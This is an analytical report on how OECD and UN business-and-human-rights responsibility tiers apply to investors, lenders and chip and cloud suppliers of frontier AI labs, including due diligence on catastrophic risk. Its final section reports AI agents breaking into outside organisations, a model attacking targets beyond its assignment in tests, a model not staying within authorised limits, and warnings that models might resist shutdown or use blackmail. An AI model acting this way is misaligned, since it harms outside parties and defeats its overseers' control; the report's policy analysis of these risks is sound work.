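Many investment firms hold shares that economically belong to someone else. A complaint about the Swiss bank UBS tested two versions of this arrangement. In June 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a human-rights organisation, complained to the Swiss NCP about the bank's connection to Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance equipment. It alleged that the authorities in Xinjiang used the equipment to monitor Uighurs.

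UBS was connected to Hikvision in two ways. It had sold an index fund that had held Hikvision shares, and it acted as custodian, holding shares in its own name for clients who had decided to buy them. Hikvision's 2018 annual report listed UBS as one of its ten largest shareholders, with more than 66 million shares, or 0.72% of the company. BankTrack and OECD Watch understood these to be the clients' shares (*Interpretation of the UN Guiding Principles regarding business relationships*, 2021).

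The Swiss NCP's *Initial Assessment* (2021) accepted the part of the complaint about the fund because the NCP could not exclude a direct link to the alleged abuses. It rejected the part about custody. UBS did not advise clients to buy Hikvision shares, so the NCP considered the bank to have a business relationship with its clients but not with Hikvision.

The two campaigning organisations asked OHCHR whether the UNGPs support this distinction, and OHCHR (2021) replied in August. According to OECD Watch, it advised that buying and holding shares creates a business relationship with the company, and that this appears equally true when a bank does so at a client's request. The link comes from the service of holding and trading the shares. OHCHR also feared that an exemption would encourage banks to arrange deals in whatever form attracted the least scrutiny.

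The Swiss NCP's view fits the purpose of the word "directly" better. A custodian did not choose the company, gets no dividend for itself and may have thousands of clients who trade every day. But those clients could not hold the shares in this way without the custodian, which also lets them invest anonymously. OHCHR dealt with the practical difficulty by limiting what the custodian has to check. The custodian should look first at its clients, and then at the companies themselves where it finds a high risk. If it discovers harm, it should first use its leverage with the client, for example through clauses in the custody contract, and approach the company if that is not possible.

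OHCHR's advice did not bind the Swiss NCP, which never reopened the custody question. The proceedings over the fund ended in December 2021, and the Society for Threatened Peoples blamed this on UBS's unwillingness to take responsibility for its passive investments (BankTrack's *Complaint proceedings against UBS discontinued*).

### Index funds

In 2014, Gillard and colleagues considered an investor in an index fund to be directly linked to harm by the companies in the index, however many firms stand between them. But the firms in the chain can divide the work. A pension fund might check whether its fund manager has a sound system for finding risks, and the manager would then check the companies. Electronics brands do something similar with conflict minerals when they inspect smelters instead of every mine. If someone reports a particular harm, everyone in the chain should use what leverage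 they have.

A second complaint, filed in January 2024 by BankTrack and two American organisations, concerned investments by UBS, Barclays, HSBC and the Swiss National Bank in CoreCivic and GEO Group, which run private prisons in the United States. The complainants alleged forced labour, among other abuses. UBS denied that its services had a direct link to these abuses, particularly through passive investments. It said that index providers decide which companies to include and that it is legally obliged to its clients to copy the index. UBS, Barclays and HSBC all refused mediation.

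The Swiss NCP's *Final Statement* (2025) recommended that UBS include passive investments in its general screening for risks and press index providers harder on human rights. UBS answered that the first recommendation ignored its contracts and its fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose money it manages. It argued that any screening of individual companies should happen when the index provider chooses them. The Swiss NCP's *Follow-Up Statement* (2026) accepted that removing companies from an index fund may not be feasible, but suggested that UBS could keep the shares and raise any salient risk it identifies directly with the company.

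The NCP seems right about what the contract prevents. An index fund that sells a company because of its human-rights record is no longer copying the index, and clients who paid for a copy could object. But the promise to copy the index doesn't stop the manager from researching the company, writing to it or voting against its directors. UBS listed engagement and voting among the methods it already uses.

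UBS's stronger arguments concern cost and leverage. Index funds compete on low fees, and an index can contain thousands of companies. A manager that cannot sell its shares also cannot threaten to leave, which is the last step the UNGPs recommend when persuasion fails. That step falls to the manager's clients, who can choose a different index. UBS reported working with clients and index providers in 2025 on custom indices with sustainability criteria.

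But indices with such criteria do not remove the problem. The fund in the Hikvision case tracked an ESG index, which considers companies' environmental, social and governance records. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights criticised the wider ESG industry in its 2024 report on investors because ESG analysis often measures risks to the investment and neglects risks to people. The Working Group did not regard ESG analysis as a substitute for human-rights due diligence.

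### Loans, underwriting and project finance

A lender's responsibility depends mainly on how much of the client's business its loan supports. Gillard and colleagues suggested that a financier which supports a company's general performance, for example through a general corporate loan, should probably respond to harm from any of the company's activities, while a lender that finances one project may only need to respond to harm from that project. In their example, a bank that helps fund a highway has no link to pollution from a dam the same developer is building elsewhere, but the pollution should prompt the bank to look more closely at the highway.

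When a bank lends to a parent company and the harm occurs at one subsidiary, this approach gives the opposite result from the banks' 2017 proximity scale. Gillard and colleagues argued that a general-purpose loan widens the range of harm the lender should examine. Their view is more convincing, because a lender that lets its client spend the money anywhere has less reason to ignore any part of the business.

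A project loan covers fewer activities but can involve the lender more deeply in the harm. Gillard and colleagues thought that a bank contributes to harm if it finances a processing plant on a community's land and the project displaces people without properly consulting them. They considered a bank directly linked to harm if it joined other lenders in financing infrastructure and the developer then broke an agreement to consult residents. The difference is that the second project had a safeguard, which the client ignored. OHCHR later made the same distinction in its 2017 advice.

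The OECD issued more detailed papers for lenders. In its 2019 paper on corporate lending and securities underwriting, it told banks to weigh much the same factors that Ruggie had listed in 2017. Its 2022 paper covers project and asset finance, where lenders often see detailed plans before they commit and can write safeguards into the contract. Underwriters have no continuing contract in which to include such safeguards.

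### What this means for AI finance

The cases and papers above suggest the following tiers for four common ways of financing AI.

| Financier | Likely tier | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An index fund that holds Microsoft or Alphabet | Directly linked | Shares create a business relationship even if the manager only copies an index; Alphabet owns a frontier lab, and Microsoft owns part of one | The manager presses the company to release models faster at the expense of safety |
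| A fund with direct shares in a lab | Directly linked | The lab's whole business depends on its models, so the fund cannot say that it invested in something else | The fund gains control or board seats, or attaches conditions that reward the lab for skipping safety tests |
| A bank that lends for a data centre | Directly linked to harm from models trained or run there | The loan pays for a particular asset that the lab uses | The bank ignores a serious risk that it should have seen, which could make it a contributor; if the lab trained and ran the model elsewhere, there may be no link |
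| An underwriter of a lab's share sale | Directly linked | The sale raises money for the whole company | The bank advises the lab to cut safety work before the sale, or asks nothing about a serious risk that it should have seen |

The index fund is further removed from an AI harm through Microsoft than through Alphabet. A dangerous Google DeepMind model would be Alphabet's own product, whereas Microsoft has only a minority stake in OpenAI, so the fund would be linked to OpenAI only through Microsoft. The Guidelines allow for such chains, but a fund manager could reasonably argue that, beyond some point no one has specified, the connection becomes one of the very loose associations that the negotiators wanted to exclude.

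An investor that buys new shares in a lab gives it money to spend on research and computing, whereas one that buys existing shares does not. This difference doesn't affect whether the investor is directly linked to a harm, because direct linkage does not require causation, but it does matter for whether the investor contributed to the harm. An investor in a private funding round can help a lab do something it could not otherwise afford, and can negotiate conditions. Someone who later buys the same lab's shares on the stock exchange has much less influence on what it does.

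The data-centre loan is also difficult because the borrower may be a cloud company, and the lab only its tenant. The bank can inspect the site's effects on local water and electricity supplies, and if it ignores a serious risk there, it could contribute to the harm in the same way as the lender to the processing plant. It will know much less about the models the tenant trains there. A lab can also move its work between data centres, so a link that depends on one building may be impossible to prove or may change from month to month. The bank could ask the cloud company to require safety commitments from its tenants, but it would have to ask before signing the loan.

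One large bank may appear in several rows of the table, with a separate tier for each service. Its underwriters might learn from a lab's confidential documents that a safety test had gone badly, while its fund managers hold shares in the lab's largest investor. Insider-trading rules generally prevent the underwriters from telling the fund managers. What the bank "should have known" is then unclear, because OHCHR's test treats the bank as one company while securities law keeps some parts of it from knowing what others know.

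## When does selling chips or cloud computing to an AI lab count as contributing to harm?

The three tiers that apply to banks and shareholders also apply to suppliers, but suppliers provide products or services instead of money. Because a processor has many uses and the buyer chooses among them, technology companies have disputed how much responsibility they keep after a sale.

### Due diligence on customers

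Most human-rights due diligence has covered the factories, farms and mines that supply a company, which are "upstream" of it. Due diligence on customers is "downstream" and covers what happens to a product or service after it leaves the company, such as when a lab trains models on a chipmaker's chips. The OECD left mining and component manufacturing out of its AI guidance because separate guidance covers them, so a chipmaker will use the AI guidance mainly for due diligence on its customers.

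In *Due Diligence in the Downstream Value Chain* (2024), a study for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Holly, Tansey and colleagues found no settled definition of "downstream". The basis for downstream responsibility is clearer, because the OECD Guidelines count companies that buy or use a company's products among its business relationships. The study's examples include construction firms that worked on stadiums for the Qatar World Cup despite allegations of severe labour abuse, and American litigation over opioid painkillers, which targeted retailers and consultancies as well as manufacturers.

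OHCHR's B-Tech project applies the UNGPs to technology. According to its paper *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a technology company can cause or contribute to harm that a third party does with its product. Due diligence should therefore often focus on how the company designs, promotes, sells and licenses its products. OHCHR's later report to the Human Rights Council, *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), covers the same subject.

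Companies object that they cannot know what all their customers do. OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) acknowledges that many different institutions and individuals can use some products almost anywhere. Resellers make the problem worse. *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, a brief by the consultancy BSR funded by the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, notes that vendors often do not fully know who buys their products. At a 2022 Danish Institute meeting, company representatives also complained that they had too little practical guidance.

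*Downstream due diligence in practice* (2023), from the Berlin legal organisation ECCHR, argues that the methods that make supplier checks manageable also work for customers. A company should start with the most severe risks and ask how its own activities raise or lower them. A cloud provider doesn't need to investigate every small website it hosts, but it should investigate a frontier lab that has committed to spend tens of billions of dollars with it, because it already has to negotiate that lab's contract individually.

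Hogan and Reyes observed in *Downstream Human Rights Due Diligence* (2023) that earlier debate had centred on products with more obvious links to grave abuse. EU lawmakers left customers' use of products out of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), although campaigners had argued that many of the technology sector's most severe risks come from that use (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*).

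Some companies check customers anyway. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecommunications networks, reviews every sales opportunity for the risk posed by the product, its purpose, the customer and the country. If the combined risk is high enough, a special team can refuse the sale or approve it with technical or contractual limits. Holly and colleagues did not evaluate whether this process had protected anyone.

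A frontier lab's order might pass all four of Ericsson's checks, because the chips are general-purpose, the stated use is lawful, the buyer is well known and the country may be the United States. But catastrophic AI risk depends more on what the resulting model can do and how well the lab controls it. The people at risk would also include many who never used the model. In *Applying the UNGPs to Technology*, BSR calls for more engagement with such non-users.

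### The OECD's surveillance example

The OECD's AI guidance gives examples of all three tiers, and the most useful one for suppliers concerns software that monitors workers. The software analyses camera footage, emails and messages, and flags behaviour such as fatigue or frequent criticism of the employer. A warehouse operator uses it without workers' informed consent and dismisses people it believes are organising a union.

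The OECD concludes that the vendor contributes to this harm because the software's intended use was likely to harm people, the vendor had not included enough safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely.

In another scenario, a university gets the same software for a productivity study but also uses it to monitor its employees without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that the vendor did not substantially facilitate this harm, because the university's stated use was unlikely to hurt anyone and the university was not foreseeably a high-risk customer. The OECD does not name the vendor's tier, but the vendor would presumably be directly linked to the harm.

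The university's copy presumably had equally weak safeguards, yet they did not make the vendor a contributor. The main difference is what the vendor could have learned about each customer and its plans. This creates a loophole if a vendor can accept whatever purpose a customer writes on a form. OHCHR's "should have known" test for banks would close it. The OECD's reference to foreseeable risk suggests a similar approach, though the example leaves unclear how much the vendor should ask.

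In the OECD's example of direct linkage, a company developing a system to detect skin cancer buys training images from a business whose workers label graphic pictures without psychological support. The OECD warns that the developer may go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it if it keeps buying and does nothing about the risk. The developer gives money to the company doing the harm, as a lender does, whereas a seller of chips or cloud computing receives money and provides the means to do harm. The reasoning still seems to apply to chip and cloud suppliers, because both kinds of continuing business can help the harm to continue.

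None of these examples shows when a chipmaker or cloud provider contributes to harm. The only supplier of AI inputs in them is the image business, and the harm is to its own workers. Campaigners criticised other omissions in the guidance. OECD Watch said it does not identify governments as possible misusers of AI. Linis-Dinco, writing for a human-rights group that works across Southeast Asia, objected in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance does not trace accountability from the technology provider "to the prison cell".

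### What decides a supplier's tier

The OECD's examples and OHCHR's advice to banks suggest four tests for suppliers: how specific the product is to the harm, whether the supplier could foresee the harm, what safeguards it provided, and whether it kept supplying after a warning. Neither body presents them as a formal list, and no single test is likely to decide a case.

Software that flags discontented workers is fairly specific to the harm of suppressing a union. A chip that trains language models can also help forecast the weather or search for new drugs. Even a data centre built for one lab is specific to that lab rather than to any harm its models might do. A chip or cloud supplier would be closer to the vendor of the surveillance software if its engineers helped a customer build a model for attacking power grids.

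The OECD expects companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A supplier to a frontier lab can foresee catastrophic harm in a general sense, since Anthropic warns of it in its prospectus. But that warning does not show that one lab is more dangerous than another. Evidence that a lab had ignored a failed safety test, or repeatedly broken its safety commitments, would be more like the warehouse operator's record.

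A supplier should provide the safeguards it controls. A chipmaker cannot make a lab's model refuse dangerous requests, but a cloud provider can protect the servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. The OECD lists model theft among the risks to consider. If thieves stole a model because the provider neglected security, then used it in an attack, the provider's omission would have facilitated the harm. The case for contribution is stronger here than when the provider secured its servers well and the lab misused the computing power.

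A chip can run for years without further help from its maker, but a cloud provider supplies its service continuously. A provider that receives a credible warning during a training run has to decide whether to keep supplying the service. The OECD suggests that sellers can use updates, customer support and servers as leverage after a sale. Providing these services also makes it harder for a seller to argue that its involvement ended with the sale.

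The OECD Guidelines also require the supplier's contribution to be substantial. This should be easier to show for large-scale computing than for a loan to a lab that already has plenty of cash, because the lab cannot train a frontier model without the computing. But OHCHR advised that lending does not by itself facilitate harm, and the same reasoning should apply to ordinary sales of computing. An essential supplier that investigated the risks and took reasonable steps to reduce them could remain directly linked to the harm without contributing to it.

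### Control points

The OECD defines "control points" as key points of visibility, leverage or transformation in a product's development or trade. Relatively few companies operate at these points, and many others have direct or indirect relationships with them. The companies at control points already face regulation and audits or soon will. The OECD's examples are semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products are built) and very large online platforms.

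Control points help companies decide whom to check. For example, a business that uses dozens of AI products could ask whether the lab behind them does proper due diligence instead of studying each product in detail, much as electronics brands inspect smelters. Control points do not determine a company's tier, because the tier does not depend on leverage.

The method works only if the company at the control point does its own checks properly. If an investor relies on a cloud provider's due diligence, and the cloud provider relies on the lab's published safety policy, both checks depend on a document the lab wrote about itself. The OECD also expects control points to face outside scrutiny already, but the three laws it cites as examples are all from the European Union.

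### Four kinds of supplier

The table applies the tests to four kinds of supplier.

| Supplier | What it can find out | What it controls after the sale | Likely tier for harm from the lab's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider that hosts training | The amount and timing of computing, but usually not the customer's data | Servers, security and access | Directly linked; a contributor if it neglects security or disregards a specific warning |
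| Chipmaker that sells through distributors | Who the distributor is, but often not who uses the chips | Updates, support and future orders | Directly linked if the chips reach the lab; a contributor if it keeps supplying a distributor that it knows sells to dangerous users |
| Supplier that also holds shares in the lab | What it learns as both supplier and investor | Supply, plus any votes or funding conditions | Directly linked in both roles; a contributor if it rewards the lab for skipping safety work |
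| Data-centre builder | The site, the design and perhaps the tenant | Very little, unless it also operates the site | Directly linked at most, and the link may be very loose |

The cloud provider is the closest of the four to the training, but it may still know little about the model. Customers encrypt data, contracts protect confidentiality, and providers generally promise not to read what customers store. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use technical and billing information to recognise large AI training runs without reading the customer's data. A provider can learn from that information that a customer is training a very large model, but not whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

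In May 2025, after internal and external reviews, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened another review, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and disabled some of the unit's services in September. It said it had examined its own business records and not the customer's content. The company could therefore learn more than it had in May without reading the customer's files, but it did so only after the Guardian's report.

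A cloud provider that resells a lab's model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude, may also belong to the OECD's Group 2, with the companies that develop the models. A reseller may know who is buying access and can look for signs of misuse, so it would be harder for it to say that it only rents out machines.

Chipmakers face a different problem because their products may pass through distributors, server makers and cloud companies before a lab uses them. The OECD recommends that companies flag high-risk sales for further checks. It also recommends that companies relying on sales partners write expectations into those partners' contracts and give them a way to report risks. It notes that companies can build these checks into existing procedures for export controls and sanctions.

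These procedures do not always stop chips from reaching the wrong users. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments for negligence in Texas, alleging that the companies had failed to stop their chips from reaching Russian weapons through resellers. Negligence law does not use the OECD's tiers, but the case raises the same question of what a chipmaker should do once it has been warned that a sales channel is diverting its chips. The alleged diversion is also much more specific than a cloud company's ordinary purchase of chips for a lab.

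A supplier that holds shares in its customer should assess each role separately, but the roles also affect each other. If Amazon learned of a serious safety problem as an investor in Anthropic, it would have difficulty claiming ignorance as a cloud provider. Broadcom's notes, which cover Anthropic's chip rent, combine credit with supply even more closely because Broadcom is financing the use of its own product.

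Even with common ownership, Anthropic might reasonably refuse to give Google, a rival developer, detailed results from its safety tests, and competition law may limit what the two companies can share. An independent assessor could examine the results and tell Google only whether they raise a serious concern.

The OECD's list of AI input suppliers does not mention companies that build data centres, although it includes other providers of physical and digital infrastructure. A builder may cause or contribute to harm at the site, for example by exposing construction workers to danger. For comparison, Holly and colleagues report that the Danish wind turbine maker Vestas assesses social risks at certain project sites before a sale, writes a plan to reduce them and sometimes places a coordinator on site.

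This approach works for a building's neighbours and workers, but the builder will usually have left by the time a lab trains a model there, so its connection to harm from the model might be too loose to count as a direct link. A company that keeps operating the data centre for the lab is closer to the cloud provider's position.

### Complaints about customers' use of technology

Holly and colleagues report that complaints about downstream harm are increasingly reaching NCPs and courts. In 2013 Privacy International and other organisations complained to the British NCP that Gamma International had supplied spyware to Bahrain, which used it against activists. In its 2015 final statement, one of the clearest early findings on downstream harm, the NCP could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company's due diligence and human-rights policies did not meet the Guidelines'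 standards.

As in the POSCO complaint against Norway's oil fund, the NCP judged Gamma's process rather than its part in a particular abuse. A cloud provider or chipmaker could face a similar finding if it had no process for considering the risks of a frontier lab's models. But Gamma's product was designed for surveillance, so the case gives little guidance on when selling a general-purpose chip counts as contributing to harm.

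In a 2025 report to the Human Rights Council, Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, accused Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon of supporting Israel's conduct with cloud and AI services. Israel rejected her report. A special rapporteur is an independent expert, so the report does not have the standing of a court judgment or of OHCHR's advice on the UNGPs.

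### Is computing just infrastructure?

Suppliers can argue that computing is like electricity, a basic service that society needs to be available to everyone. A power company doesn't ask whether each factory it serves is making something dangerous. If cloud providers had to judge their customers' work, they might read private data, refuse unpopular customers or use safety as an excuse to hurt competitors. A handful of companies would gain even more power over who can develop AI.

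These are good reasons not to hold suppliers responsible for everything their customers do, and the UNGPs don't do so. They are weaker reasons not to check the largest customers at all. Household electricity is a standard service, but a contract to supply a frontier lab with tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing is negotiated. The supplier will already investigate whether the lab can pay, and it may invest in the lab or resell its models.

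Cloud companies do not treat their services as entirely neutral. In 2021 Amazon closed accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, after Amnesty International reported that NSO was using Amazon's servers. Amazon acted on outside evidence and did not have to monitor all its customers. The case is easier to judge than a frontier lab's because investigators had already connected NSO's software to attacks on particular people.

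Another version of the argument is that refusing to supply a lab achieves nothing because another company will. This is plausible for ordinary servers but less so for advanced chips and very large computing clusters, because few companies can provide them. That scarcity is also why chipmakers are control points.

The privacy objection is strongest against reading a lab's files or monitoring its prompts. The OECD suggests a less intrusive approach: suppliers ask high-risk AI developers which serious risks they have identified, how they rank them, what they are doing about them and how they measure the results. If a developer does not provide enough detail, the supplier can consult academic studies, safety ratings or reports by outside organisations while still pressing for answers.

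## What would due diligence on catastrophic AI risk involve?

Asking a lab about its risks is only one part of due diligence. The OECD divides the process into six steps: a company adopts a policy, identifies and ranks the risks, acts on them, tracks the results, tells outsiders what it has done, and helps remedy any harm. For an investor or supplier, identifying the risks is probably the hardest step, because the lab holds most of the evidence.

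### Adopting a policy

Before negotiating, an investor or supplier should decide what it will ask and who can refuse a deal. The OECD suggests setting thresholds for severity and likelihood that trigger closer checks, and making senior managers and the board responsible for them. A cloud provider could, for example, send every contract for training a frontier model to a board committee and let its sales staff approve ordinary customers.

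A salesperson whose bonus depends on signing a lab has little reason to look for problems, so the OECD recommends linking staff incentives to the policy. It also asks companies to consider whether their own business practices make it harder for a partner to behave responsibly. A financier should therefore examine the revenue targets and deadlines it sets for a lab as well as the lab's conduct.

A company's human-rights checks have to match the danger involved, however few people it employs. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to interpreting the UNGPs, gives the example of a company with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict area. A venture firm with a few partners and an early stake in a lab is in a similar position, although it can share the cost of checks with other investors, as the OECD encourages small companies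 to do.

The policy should also state how much weight to give the benefits of AI. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic tells investors that AI could bring leaps in curing diseases and raise productivity across the economy. Under the United Nations guide, a benefit in one area cannot offset a human-rights harm in another. The OECD lets companies weigh an AI system's benefits when they choose between safeguards. The two positions are compatible if benefits can influence which safeguard a lab uses, but not whether the lab needs one. For example, benefits could justify limiting a model to vetted users instead of withholding it.

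### Which risks to look for

Each company has to draw up its own list of risks, because the OECD took a "risk-agnostic approach" so that its guidance would stay useful as people learn more about AI. The OECD refers companies to other frameworks for descriptions of particular risks. Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts about 20 of these frameworks and says the guidance focuses on process so that it can apply across countries.

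Trade unions and campaigners disliked this choice. TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, said in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that unions had expected concrete actions for particular risks, with clear examples, which they could have used to show companies where their practice fell short. It called the result "little more than a collection of broadly available information". OECD Watch made a similar complaint but valued the text for applying all six steps to AI, including some that other AI standards neglect. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* set out both objections and concluded that companies should use the guidance anyway, because it covers the whole chain from suppliers to users.

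The critics were mostly thinking of workers, the environment and repressive governments, but their objection applies to catastrophic AI risk too. The OECD's list of potentially high-risk uses includes weapons and critical infrastructure, but not a system that acts outside its operators' control. The OECD's examples of grave or widespread harm include AI that determines prison sentences, sexual blackmail with generated images, and data centres that use too much of a community's water. A bank's compliance officer who relied only on these examples could finish the assessment without considering mass deaths.

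The OECD had a reasonable case for not listing AI risks, since any list written in early 2026 would soon have needed additions. But it could have published an open list and kept updating it, which would have made it harder for a lab to claim that loss of control was outside the scope of the due-diligence questions. The OECD planned something similar, an online tool on AI risks that it intended to launch in mid-2026 and update over time (OECD).

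### What to ask the lab

The OECD lists six kinds of information that investors and suppliers should gather from a high-risk AI developer. Frontier labs already publish some of the information in most of these categories.

| What to ask for | Where labs publish an answer | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The standards the lab has committed to follow | Its safety framework, which sets danger levels for models and the safeguards each level requires | Any assurance that the lab will keep a commitment when it becomes expensive |
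| The serious risks it has found | Risk reports, and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results | Models that only the lab's staff use; evidence the lab keeps confidential |
| How it decides which risks come first | The thresholds in its safety framework | The reasons for the thresholds; how rare disasters rank against everyday harms |
| What it is doing about them, and by when | Safety roadmaps and system cards | Deadlines and results that an outsider could check |
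| How it knows whether its measures work | Outside evaluations and incident reports | Tests that the lab did not allow; incidents it has not noticed or disclosed |
| What it does to remedy harm | Incident reports, to a limited extent | Who would compensate victims, and with what money |

A lab writes its own safety framework and can change it. Anthropic's framework once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give investors more information. An investor could ask for notice before the lab weakens a commitment, or write the commitment into its own contract with the lab.

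System cards contain much more technical detail, but their most important conclusion is often a judgment. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. An investor cannot check that judgment from the card, but can ask how close the model came to the threshold, whether any of the testers disagreed, and what result would have changed the decision.

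Outside evaluations provide a check on the lab's account, but readers have to know what the evaluators tested. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). These figures are more relevant to what might happen if someone stole the model or the safeguards failed, and don't describe what the public can do with Astra. Anthropic warns that people may get around its safeguards or disable them by accident, and that the safeguards may become outdated (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

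Labs may refuse to share more because of trade secrets or security. The OECD suggests non-disclosure agreements, or giving the information to a trusted industry body. It does not generally expect companies to reveal anything that would damage their competitive position, but it makes an exception for information that investors need to make decisions and avoid being misled, which gives investors a stronger claim than suppliers. Once a lab is listed, however, a fund that receives confidential test results may have to stop trading the shares, so many funds would rather the lab published them.

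### Ranking rare and common harms

An investor cannot press a lab on every harm at once, so it has to decide which comes first, and the answer depends heavily on the method it uses. Suppose there is a 90% chance that, within ten years, a lab's model reveals private information about 10 million people, and a small chance that the model helps to cause a catastrophe that kills 100 million. To compare the two, the investor must decide how many privacy leaks count as much as one death. This example uses 1,000.

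The leak scores 0.9 × 10 million = 9 million. The catastrophe scores 100 million × 1,000 = 100 billion, multiplied by its probability.

| Chance of the catastrophe within ten years | Score | First priority if severity and likelihood are multiplied | First priority if severity dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 billion | Catastrophe, by about 110 times | Catastrophe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | Catastrophe, but only just | Catastrophe |
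| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | Privacy leak, by 90 times | Catastrophe |

Multiplying severity by likelihood ranks the catastrophe first if its probability is above roughly 1 in 11,000. If a death counted as only 100 leaks, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,100. The OECD does not prescribe a formula for combining severity and likelihood, and multiplying them is only one way to do it. An investor could not put the forecasts of human extinction by 2100 mentioned earlier straight into the table, because they cover all AI developers and a much longer period.

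The last column follows the United Nations guide, which holds that the low probability of a severe harm does not offset its severity. The guide suggests that companies check whether their systems give a severe potential harm priority "regardless of its probability". Its main reason is that when a company delays action on a potential harm, what matters most is whether the harm could be remedied afterwards. A lab can tell people about a leak and at least partly compensate them, but it cannot remedy a death.

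Another argument for the UN's approach is practical. Nobody can check a probability estimate for an event that has never happened, so an investor that wanted to avoid the subject could choose a low number. The guide also forbids companies from comparing the cost of preventing a harm with the cost of being held to account for it. That comparison would be especially misleading for a catastrophe, because a lab's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however many people die.

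Foreseeability limits the severity rule, which would otherwise put any imaginable disaster first. The guide expects companies to act on risks they should reasonably have known about, which excludes a scenario with no evidence behind it. The OECD expects companies to consider and monitor both a rare severe risk and a common milder one, and an investor can easily ask a lab about both. The ranking in the table therefore matters mainly when the lab has to choose between them, for example because its best engineers can work on only one problem before a release. If the leak has already happened, the lab owes the victims a remedy wherever the leak ranks in the table.

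### What should a financier have known by late 2026?

OHCHR's test for whether a bank facilitates harm includes what the bank "should have known". According to the United Nations guide, not knowing about an abuse is a poor defence for any company if due diligence would have revealed the risk. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, outsiders will judge the company by how quickly and well it responds.

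Misuse was foreseeable before 2026. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a September 2025 incident in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Evidence that AI systems could act outside their instructions grew much stronger in 2026.

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Later in July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity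 tests*, July 2026).

OpenAI also named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" danger level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), about seven months after it first treated a model as "High", a lower level. It then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

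In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic gives potential buyers general warnings of catastrophe and cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what AI autonomy can lead to, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warns that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, and might pass their flaws on to the models they help to build (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

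The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length alone is weak evidence, and the filing is about risks to investors. For example, Anthropic warns that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new models, and that this could harm its business. An investor doing human-rights due diligence has to ask who else it could harm. The filing's tone may also mislead, since on Mowshowitz's reading it treats problems of controlling the models as mostly routine. An underwriter that relied only on the prospectus might therefore be less worried than one that also read the system cards and incident reports.

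After the summer of 2026, a financier could not plausibly claim that a lab's agents breaking into outside systems was unforeseeable. The incidents are weaker evidence that mass deaths are foreseeable, because they did limited damage and none came close to a catastrophe. But most plans for preventing a catastrophe assume that labs can keep their systems confined during testing, and several systems got out. A financier is therefore required to ask about confinement, even if it doubts that a disaster is likely.

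A bank that lent to a lab in January 2026 had less evidence about the risks than one that lends in November. It should still consider the new evidence, since the United Nations guide calls for new assessments before major decisions, when conditions change, and periodically throughout a relationship. For a frontier lab, that could mean reviewing the risks before each major model release and after each serious incident.

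Some of this evidence counts in the labs' favour. OpenAI's tests found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company held the model back. If financiers held every disclosure against the labs, the labs would have a reason to disclose less. A lab that reports no incidents may be safe or may have poor monitoring.

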